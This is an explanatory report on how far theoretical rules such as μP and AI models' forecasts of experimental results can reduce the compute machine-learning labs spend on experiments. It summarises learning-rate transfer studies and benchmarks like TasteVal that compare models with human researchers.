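$$\Delta h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_{ij}\,x_j \approx c\,\eta\,n$$

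Here $c$ doesn't depend on the width. The terms add up instead of cancelling because Adam computed the updates from the same inputs that they now multiply. For a step to change the output by the same amount at every width, $\eta n$ has to stay constant, so the learning rate has to be proportional to $1/n$.

Increasing the width from 256 to 8,192 multiplies $n$ by 32, so the learning rate has to fall 32-fold, for example from 0.0032 to 0.0001. At the old rate, each step would change the outputs 32 times too much. If the updates were as random as the starting weights, the terms would partly cancel, and cutting the rate about 5.7-fold would be enough.

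The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, needs a different rule. Its learning rate should stay constant as the network gets wider, because the layer doesn't add anything up across the width. If a developer uses one rate for the whole network, either the hidden layers change too fast or the embeddings barely learn. μP avoids this by giving each kind of layer its own rule.

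| Part of the network | Learning rate when width grows 32-fold | Variance of the starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | 32 times lower | 32 times lower |
| Output layer | 32 times lower | 1,024 times lower |

Yang and colleagues first tried μP on a small image classifier trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. With standard settings, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, but with μP it stayed about the same.

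### Tuning a small model instead of a large one

In their largest test, Yang and colleagues chose settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They cut its width from 4,096 to 256 to make a proxy model with about 40 million parameters. They then trained the proxy 467 times with random combinations of settings, using 4 billion tokens for most runs and 16 billion for the rest. The full model would train on 300 billion. About a fifth of the proxy runs diverged. The learning rate and the size of the starting weights mattered most. The team settled on starting weights 2.5 times the default size, so the size of the starting weights had still needed tuning under the old initialization rule.

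The 467 runs together took about 7% as much compute as training the full model once. The full model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model the team retrained with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on a range of tests as the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

Some of the improvement may come from two other differences between the models. The retrained model used an older way of encoding word positions by mistake. The μP model also used more precise arithmetic than the retrained model, because it kept diverging at lower precision.

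A smaller test on a German-to-English translation model was fairer. With the same compute, the team could try five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. They repeated each kind of search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 when they tuned the small model and 35.00 when they tuned the full one. The gap was larger among unlucky searches, with 25th-percentile scores of 35.27 and 33.62 respectively. When the team copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

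In these tests, theory saved compute by making experiments smaller, not by reducing their number. The team ran 467 of them, several times as many as Hugging Face needed for all of SmolLM3, and could do so because each one was so small.

μP can also help a lab find out why a large run is failing. A model with 6 billion parameters in another project kept breaking down during training. The team converted its settings for a model with 100 million parameters, which broke down in the same way, and solved the problem by retuning the small model.

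Rules like this also make small experiments more reliable. A new design can fail in a large model only because its learning rate was suited to the small one, and a lab might reject a good idea as a result. But μP doesn't cover every setting. Dropout and weight decay, which keep a model from memorising its training data, depend on the amount of data, and Yang and colleagues found that they don't carry over well. They also warned that settings might not carry over to different data or tasks.

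### A proof for width and new rules for depth

For several years, the evidence that the best learning rate stays the same across widths under μP came from experiments and informal arguments. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026), released in November 2025, gave the first proof. It covers networks of any depth, but only linear ones (without ReLU or any other nonlinear function) trained with plain gradient descent. Under μP, the best rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the width $n$ grows, while with standard settings it shrinks towards zero. After one training step, the gap between the best rate under μP and that fixed value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from a width of 256 to 8,192 makes it about 5.7 times smaller.

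In this simple case, theory can even supply the best rate itself. For a very wide network with $L$ trained layers and a single training example, Hayou's result for the first step reduces to:

$$\eta = \frac{1}{L\,k}$$

Here $k$ is the average of the squared inputs. A researcher could work this out without training anything. For a language model, theory shows only how the best rate changes with size, so someone still has to find the rate at one size by experiment.

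Depth is harder than width. Yang and colleagues had only experimental evidence that settings carry over to deeper networks, and one kind of Transformer was an exception. Wu and colleagues derived a rule for several kinds of network:

$$\eta(L) = \eta(L_0)\left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{-3/2}$$

According to this rule, a network four times as deep needs a learning rate eight times lower, which corresponds to an exponent of −1.5. Searches for the best rate at each depth, across three kinds of image network and three sets of photos, gave exponents from −1.18 to −1.57, with an average of −1.38. At the average exponent, the rate should fall 6.8-fold for four times the depth, which is close to the prediction. At −1.18, it should fall only 5.1-fold. A direct test used the best rate at one depth to set the rate at others. The result was typically off by a factor of about 2.1 when the rate was left unchanged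 and about 1.14 when it was adjusted by the rule.

In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate for language models fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as they grew from 8 layers to 24 and became proportionally wider. With a rule called Depth-μP, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. The lowest loss at each depth was about the same either way, so the rule saved tuning but didn't produce better models. The formula from the image networks would have predicted a roughly fivefold fall without Depth-μP, rather than the twofold fall observed. The language models used a different optimizer, so this doesn't refute the formula, but researchers would need to test a depth rule before relying on it in a new set-up. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes transfer across depth as unsettled for some designs.

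The errors can be tiny within the range researchers have tested. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) used a single base learning rate and adjusted it by rule for width and the amount of training data. Across several widths and a fourfold range of data, the loss was never more than 0.005 above what the best rate would have given. For comparison, the losses of Shazeer's eight feed-forward layers spanned a range of 0.05.

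### Where fitted formulas did better

Hayou notes that tests of μP on language models and image generators have had mixed results. One of the largest went against it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared μP with a formula that they fitted to experiments. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, choosing from a list of seven learning rates. The best rates roughly followed this pattern:

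$$\eta \propto N^{-0.22}\,D^{-0.35}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Doubling $N$ lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling $D$ lowers it by about 22%.

The team then used each method to set the learning rate for two larger models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and trained them on 500 billion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (1.3 billion in the larger one). The fitted formula gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage of training on higher-quality text, the smaller model scored 43.5% on the MMLU test with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μP. On a similar test in Chinese, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with μP.

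Zhou and colleagues suggest that Transformers have changed since 2022. One purpose of μP is to stop certain numbers inside attention from growing with width, but the researchers' models include a step called QK-norm that already limits those numbers. When they left QK-norm out of the calculation, the numbers grew as the 2022 paper had described. They haven't tested the formula on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

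Fitting the formula took a lot of compute. If the team trained every combination of size and learning rate, it did 28 runs of about 120 billion tokens each, which together would have used roughly as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model. The team's μP search also took a lot of compute, because its proxy had 2 billion parameters. But a lab can reuse the formula for other sizes, so the fitting compute per model falls as the lab trains more models.

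μP may also have trouble with much deeper networks. Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, tuned a network of 12 blocks on small photos and used μP to set the learning rate for four networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They compared the results with those of networks tuned directly on ImageNet and with a rule of their own.

| Network | Accuracy with μP | With the researchers' own rule | Tuned on ImageNet |
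|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.2% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| ViT-B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Swin-T | 79.4% | 79.4% | 80.4% |
| Swin-B | 79.9% | 82.2% | 82.5% |

μP did well on the first three networks, which are about as deep as the one the team had tuned. Swin-B is much deeper, with 18 blocks in its third stage alone, and there μP fell 2.6 points short of direct tuning. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they were stretching the method, since its inventors tuned the small model on the same data as the large one. But the data changed for all four networks and only the deep one did badly, so depth is the more likely cause. That is also what one would expect from a theory that covers only width.

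Their own rule sets the learning rate from the shape of each layer and one constant, which they found by trying five values on small image networks. They hadn't derived it from theory, yet it came within 0.3 points of direct tuning on Swin-B. On the small photos, the constant worked up to a width of 384, but it greatly reduced accuracy at widths of 512 and above.

### Derived rules and scaling laws

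A scaling law is a fitted rule too. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 120 billion tokens and used a scaling law to estimate the loss at 500 billion. It has the same form as the formula that Magnusson and colleagues fitted, with data in place of compute. The formula has three unknowns, so a researcher needs at least three measurements. Suppose the loss is 2.50 after 10 billion tokens, 2.30 after 40 billion and 2.20 after 160 billion. The second fourfold increase in data brought half the improvement of the first. If the improvement keeps halving, the loss will be 2.15 after 640 billion tokens and will never go below 2.10. The researcher can skip the 640-billion-token run only by assuming that the pattern continues. The three measurements don't explain why the improvement halves. On different text it might shrink faster or more slowly, and finding out would take new runs.

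The $1/n$ in μP comes from counting the terms in a sum, so a theorist can derive it before anyone trains a network. Experiments are needed only to find the constant that multiplies it, such as the learning rate of 0.006 found in the GPT-3 test. In a fitted rule, the exponents also come from experiments.

If a derived rule stops working, researchers can look for the false assumption behind it, as Zhou's team did with attention. A fitted rule can stop working anywhere outside the range of the original runs, often with no warning. For about two years, developers were misled by a fitted rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which they replaced in 2022.

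But fitted rules can pick up effects that theorists have left out. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that μP doesn't directly cover increases in training data. In Zhou's formula, the amount of data affects the best learning rate more than model size does. A developer can combine theory with fitted rules. The set-up that lost at most 0.005, for instance, had separate corrections for width and data.

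### Whether theory replaced the experiments

μP wasn't a summary of experiments that people had already done. Yang and Hu derived it to study how very wide networks learn, and being able to carry over learning rates was a useful by-product. The settings it led to for GPT-3 were also ones that researchers would probably have missed, because they normally choose settings that suit less precise arithmetic.

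Researchers still needed many experiments to find out why μP works. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) points out that the derivation of μP rests on assumptions that don't hold in practice. It assumes, for example, that the number of training steps is small compared with the width and that the amount of data stays fixed as the model grows. Kalra and Barkeshli compared μP with a standard set-up that lowers the learning rate of every layer in proportion to $1/n$. The two differ in four ways, and the researchers tested all 16 combinations on language models with up to about a billion parameters.

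Nearly all of μP's advantage came from one of the four changes, keeping the embedding layer's learning rate high, so a developer could make that change alone and get about the same benefit. The benefit may depend on the architecture, because Zhou and colleagues gained almost nothing from giving embeddings and other parts of the network their own learning rates.

In this case theory acted as a very good prior. It narrowed the many changes researchers might have tried to four, and experiments then showed that one of them mattered far more than the rest. The rule also continues to save compute, because each developer who uses it can tune a small model instead of a large one. Researchers working on learning mechanics hope to find more rules of this kind.

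So far, though, such rules cover only a small part of what a lab has to decide. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives a table for adjusting the learning rate, starting weights and weight decay as a Transformer gets wider and deeper. These are all settings for a design that someone has already chosen. The table applies only to the AdamW optimizer, and a new optimizer may need new rules. *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) presents an optimizer that has no such rules yet, so the paper tunes its deeper model by hand.

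μP can show how to widen a Transformer, but Shazeer couldn't have used it to predict that gated blocks would beat the standard one, and Hugging Face couldn't have used it to choose which collection of text to train on. It can reduce the compute needed for such comparisons, because a lab can tune each option on a small model. But the lab still has to train models with both options to see which is better.

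Reinforcement learning is even less settled. None of these rules covers which tasks to use, how to reward the model or how long to train. Wu and colleagues haven't yet tested even their depth rule in reinforcement learning, and list it as future work.

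## How well AI models predict the results of experiments

Even without a theoretical rule, a researcher can make an educated guess about an experiment's result. If AI models guessed reliably enough, a lab could skip the experiment. Several teams have tested models' guesses against real results.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to answer harmful requests. The models had to predict which idea had won on more benchmarks. They couldn't have memorized the answers, because at least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after their training data ended.

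Ordinary models did badly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right even with a tool for searching older papers, and the reasoning model o3 did about the same. But the test presented every pair twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if the model chose the right idea both times, so random guessing would score 25%. A model that could reliably pick the right idea in 36% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest would score 52%, so these models may have predicted better than scores near 50% suggest.

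Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, which raised its accuracy to 77%. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored 48%, no better than guessing between the two.

They also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on language-model topics, with five people per pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%), though luck could explain much of the gap. But the researchers clearly found the task hard. They agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins. They spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so they might judge ideas in their own projects much better.

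Published papers are an unrepresentative source of test questions, because people tend to publish when their new idea wins. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested it on 35 unpublished projects that researchers had done for another study, and it got 63.6% right. This is well below 77% but close to its score on the 45 pairs, so the topics may just have been harder.

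Even small models can learn to predict which of two research ideas will work better. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained models with 8 billion parameters on most of them. Before training, the models were right 30% of the time or less. Afterwards they reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. A version trained to explain its choices reached 71.35%. Mule and colleagues note that researchers often work out why a method won only after seeing the results, which may be why explanations helped so little.

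Their main test was easier than real forecasting because they split the ideas from each period between training and testing, so a model could learn from papers newer than the ones in the test. They report that the skill also carried over to newer results from other fields and to the pairs that Wen's team had collected.

### Predicting the size of an effect

A lab also needs to know how much an idea will improve the score, since the experiment may not be worth running for a tiny gain. In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict the score itself.

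Bansal and colleagues used eight small tasks from past machine learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds in photos and predicting New York taxi fares. For each task they started from a working program with a middling score. Three AI models proposed changes to it, wrote the code and trained the result. To get a good mix of outcomes, the researchers asked for half of the changes to worsen the score while still looking sensible. This gave 288 ideas, of which 269 were usable.

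The team then gave five models the old program, its score, the idea and the new code, and had them predict the new score. To combine tasks with different scales, the team divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the real changes on that task.

| Model | Variance explained ($R^2$) | Correct direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
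| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

An $R^2$ of 1 would mean the predictions followed the real changes perfectly, apart from a constant scale, and 0 would mean no relationship. The best model explained about half the variance. The slope shows how much the predicted change grew for each unit of real change. All the slopes are below 1, so the models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

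But underestimating large effects isn't necessarily a mistake. A forecaster who can't foresee everything should make moderate predictions, and the largest real changes will then usually exceed them. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average, the slope equals $R^2$, which would be 0.49 for Opus 5.5. Its slope was higher than that. To find out how large the real change was for each unit that Opus 5.5 predicted, one can divide the two:

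$$\frac{R^2}{\text{slope}} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the real gain averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. The corresponding average was below one standard deviation for all five models, so a lab that used their predictions should expect somewhat smaller effects than predicted.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Two of the ideas suggest why. For the task of predicting which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, one idea was to tell the program whether the giver's username was known. A giver presumably exists only if someone sent a pizza, so a good reasoner could see that this would help a lot. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the real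 gain was 2.75. Kimi K3 predicted a loss. For dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger in the first stage of training, and predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a loss, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, $R^2$ rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for the other two. The three strongest models also did better when they saw the code as well as the idea, and only Opus 5.5 benefited from a description and a small sample of the data, but most of these differences were within the margin of error. The stronger models gained more from reasoning, which gives some support to the view that better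 reasoners will replace more experiments. But even at its highest setting, the best model left about half of the variance unexplained.

Some of that variance may be noise that nobody could predict, because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. Two models separately carried out the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result both times, so differences in the code explain little of the variance. But prediction would probably be harder for a lab choosing among serious proposals, because it wouldn't include changes meant to make results worse. The tasks were also small, with runs limited to 15 minutes, and none involved training a language model.

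### Ranking ideas and skipping runs

Predictions this accurate are useful for deciding what to run first, because by the earlier selection formula Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would yield about 70% of the best idea's gain. But they are a poor substitute for running the experiment. Suppose Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of one standard deviation. If its errors follow a bell curve, the actual gain will average 0.8 in the same units, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so there is a 13% chance that the idea makes the score worse.

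Errors also accumulate when a lab has many decisions to make. Someone who got each of ten on-off choices right 82% of the time would get all ten right only 14% of the time, if the errors were independent. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the models were more accurate about changes with large effects, so many of the wrong choices would matter little. A lab could accept the model's answer where a mistake would do little harm and run experiments on the rest.

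When a choice does matter, researchers can use the prediction as a prior. Opus 5.5 predicts the direction of effects accurately enough that, by the earlier calculation for noisy runs, this would save a little over a quarter of the runs if its confidence in each prediction were also well calibrated.

### Forecasts by the agents that design the experiments

Bansal and colleagues gave models a program to improve, but a research agent often has to decide for itself what to test, and it might know more about an experiment it designed. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested this with six models and seven recent papers on language processing. Each model read a paper and its code, searched the literature and designed five small experiments. For each experiment, it set a threshold and gave the probability that the result would pass it. It also ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to run. Each model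 did all this once alone and once as a team of copies with different roles. A separate AI then tried to carry out all 415 experiments.

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always stated 50% would score 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who always stated the pass rate on the other papers.

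However, a fresh copy of the same model did about equally well after reading only the paper and the five plans, so the agents' own reading and searching did not measurably improve their forecasts. This may partly be because each plan had to be detailed enough for another AI to carry out, and so may already have contained most of what the agent had learned. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a score of 0.179, better than the agents. Averaging also improved the academics' forecasts in DellaVigna and Pope's study.

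The agents showed less skill at judging which experiments were worth running. Three AI auditors looked at the results and picked the most valuable experiment in each set of five. The agent's first choice matched theirs 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent had written down first matched about as often, and the agents mostly ranked their experiments in the order they had written them.

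They also tended to favour experiments that were likely to pass. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. But AI reviewers found that half of the well-conducted experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, usually against the hypothesis. An agent that runs only the experiments it expects to pass would miss those results. Kanke included no human researchers for comparison, so the study can't show whether people would rank the experiments better.

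### Judging proposals that nobody has run

Besides predicting scores, a researcher has to judge whether a question matters and whether a method could answer it. Often there is no result to check these judgments against.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. The paper kept only pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%.

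A model gets a pair right if it picks the same proposal as the researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% of the pairs right. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. So models that can predict many experimental results still don't reliably agree with researchers' judgments of proposals.

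That is a real gap, and it may exist because the researchers see something the models miss or because they share preferences that have little to do with what would work. Nobody ran the proposals, so *TASTE* can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers in Wen's study did no better than chance at predicting results, so agreement with experts isn't always a sign of good judgment. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the models nor the people had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

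Other tests use different substitutes for experimental results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' judgments of 1,099 proposals, taken from papers submitted to a major machine learning conference, with the reviewers' scores for soundness. According to Kanke, the models were strongly biased towards approval. A lab that used them to filter ideas would save little compute, because it would still run most of the bad ones. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster. They did badly, but its developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of research taste.

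Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test closer to daily research. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

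Anthropic chose only moments where the researcher could have done better, so these figures don't show that models have better judgment than people. Models might suggest many bad detours when the researcher is on the right track, which the test didn't measure. The increase is still some evidence that better models will waste fewer runs. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires.

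### What records of past experiments add

Wen and Mule both got their largest gains by training models on the results of earlier research. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how much such results help. The team gathered 2,653 records of experiments, each describing a change to a system and its effect. The experiments covered nine set-ups, including pretraining small language models, reinforcement learning on code, and making a finished model answer faster.

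In their main tests, they asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes it hadn't seen, with or without the records in its prompt. They scored its ranking of the changes with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. They compared it with a simple statistical method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments.

| Set-up | Claude Opus 5, no records | Claude Opus 5, with records | Simple method, same records |
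|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Teaching a model maths from another model's answers | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Faster answers from a finished model | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The records helped in every case. On OLMo3-100M, Wang and colleagues also compared the effect of records with that of extra reasoning. Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89. Of the 13 models they tried, the worst with records did slightly better than the best without. This is evidence against the idea that thinking alone can replace most experiments, at least for current models, though it is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument that a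 good reasoner could learn a lot from existing data.

Records from other set-ups helped less. When Opus 5 made predictions for each of five small language models using only records from the other four, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The average error in the predicted size of the effects fell by only 7%, and it rose on one model. The records therefore improved the ranking of effects much more than the estimates of their size, which a lab would need in order to skip a run.

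Applying old lessons mechanically could be worse than having no records. The simple method's average correlation was only 0.36 when it had to rely on records from other set-ups. In one case, it predicted that a variant of the optimizer Muon would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error), because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Without any records, Opus 5 predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

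A good ranking of experiments can save a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues divided the OLMo3-100M test experiments into groups of 16, had three chosen from each group either at random or by Opus 5, and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of all 16. The average shortfall was 0.0132 bits per byte for random choices, 0.0028 for Opus 5's choices without records, and 0.0007 for its choices with them. A lab that ran only the three experiments Opus 5 chose would use about a fifth as much compute as one that ran all 16, and its best result would be almost as good. Opus 5 achieved most of the improvement without the records, though much of its prior knowledge presumably came from written accounts of other people's experiments.

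Somebody also has to run the experiments that go into the records. Wang's collection took 171,862 GPU hours, slightly more than Hugging Face spent on ablations, debugging and a restart for SmolLM3. In another test, Opus 5 chose 24 experiments over eight rounds, and the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when it started with 244 records from the same set-up. Running 244 experiments just to choose 24 others somewhat better would be wasteful, unless the lab needed those 244 results anyway or can reuse them for many later decisions. Such reuse seems possible, since records from other set-ups still brought a gain of 11.6%.

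A large lab could benefit from this at little extra cost, because it already has records of a huge number of small runs, including failures it never published. It has far fewer records of large runs. The language models in Wang's pretraining experiments had at most 190 million parameters, and it isn't known how well lessons from models that small would carry over to the largest ones.

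## Whether more capable models reach the same result with less compute

Another way to test a model's research judgment is to give it a fixed amount of compute and see how far it gets. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) did this with models and human experts, who worked on the same problems with the same chips. It is the closest test so far of whether better researchers need less compute for their experiments.

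### Eight problems and 40 GPU hours

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote TasteVal's eight tasks from scratch and haven't published them, so models can't have seen solutions in their training data. The tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning existing models, predicting people's preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The paper illustrates the format with a similar task that wasn't part of the test. The researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on them, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally. The German pages contain about 1.2 billion tokens and the Zulu pages only 12 million. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu pages more than four times, and the researcher has to find out whether that would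 lower the average loss.

Each researcher has 40 GPU hours and describes experiments to the same coder, Claude Opus 4.8. The coder isn't told whether the researcher is a person or a model. Another AI rejects any instructions so vague that the coder would have to make research decisions. After an experiment, the researcher sees the score on a validation set, while a separate test set determines the final result.

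The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt, out of three on average, whereas a model's multiplier is an average over six runs per task. The comparison therefore somewhat favours the humans.

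### How the multiplier works

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. On their scale, 0 is a deliberately poor solution and 1 is the expert's final result. A model that reaches 1 in 20 hours, when the expert took 40, has a compute multiplier of 2, even if it later finishes at 1.5. A weaker model that takes 40 hours to reach its final score, when the expert reached that score in 10, has a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25.

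Once a model has passed the expert's best score, this comparison shows only how soon it did so. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the results into expert units.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
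| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means Opus 5.5 needed about 17 GPU hours to match what the best experts did in 40. Four models scored above 1, but only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1.

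Opus 5.5 also proposed about half as many experiments as the experts, but it didn't necessarily do fewer training runs. The experts usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1, for example, put several training runs into one experiment. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 wrote its own code instead of instructing a coder. It fitted about three times as many training runs into the same 40 hours and did about equally well, with a multiplier of 0.80. Compute is therefore a better measure of efficiency here than the number of experiments.

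### Why the multiplier sped up and final scores didn't

Until December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5 months). But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Both can be true because progress slows during a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours to reach 1. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.25 and one that finishes at 1 has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% higher final score quadruples the multiplier.

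The published results show this pattern. Each doubling of the multiplier came with a final score about 40% higher from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but only about 17% higher from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. So some of the acceleration may come from models reaching the flat part of the expert's curve, where a small improvement takes many GPU hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated the trends as if every run had stopped early, while scores were still climbing quickly. The multiplier then doubled more slowly and final scores doubled faster (every 10.5 months with a 5-hour limit), as we would expect if this explanation is right.

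A lab can still match the expert's result with less than half the compute, but if it uses 40 hours to get the best result it can, it beats the expert's score by only 14%.

### More thinking between experiments

The 40-hour limit covers experiments but not the researcher's thinking, so Jaffe and Sherburn could test how much extra thinking makes up for limited compute. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it reason more between experiments on six of the tasks by not letting it sit idle until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished.

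This made Opus 5 about 1.38 times as efficient as it was at its normal maximum. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. The model searched the literature more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions before a result came in. It also set conditions for stopping an experiment early.

The multiplier doesn't count the compute used for thinking. The extra reasoning raised the total cost of a run by 53%, far more than it could have saved in chip time. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, with $100 going to 40 GPU hours at $2.50 each and about $182 to the AI models that did the thinking, coding and checking. Matching the expert in 17 hours instead of 40 saves only about $57 of chip time. Human experts were far more expensive, at about $9,100 per run including salary, but thinking isn't a cheap substitute for small experiments. The same amount of thinking would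 cost very little compared with experiments that use a thousand GPUs.

### Predictions, noise and new ideas

If the models saved compute by working out results in advance, they should predict those results well. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test, given each experiment's description and the earlier results from the same run. They measured the errors relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next.

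A forecaster who always predicted a repeat of the last score would have an average error of 0.61. Some error is unavoidable because results vary with the random seed. The team repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds and found that even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average would have an error of about 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, which puts theirs at about 0.41. If the current trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

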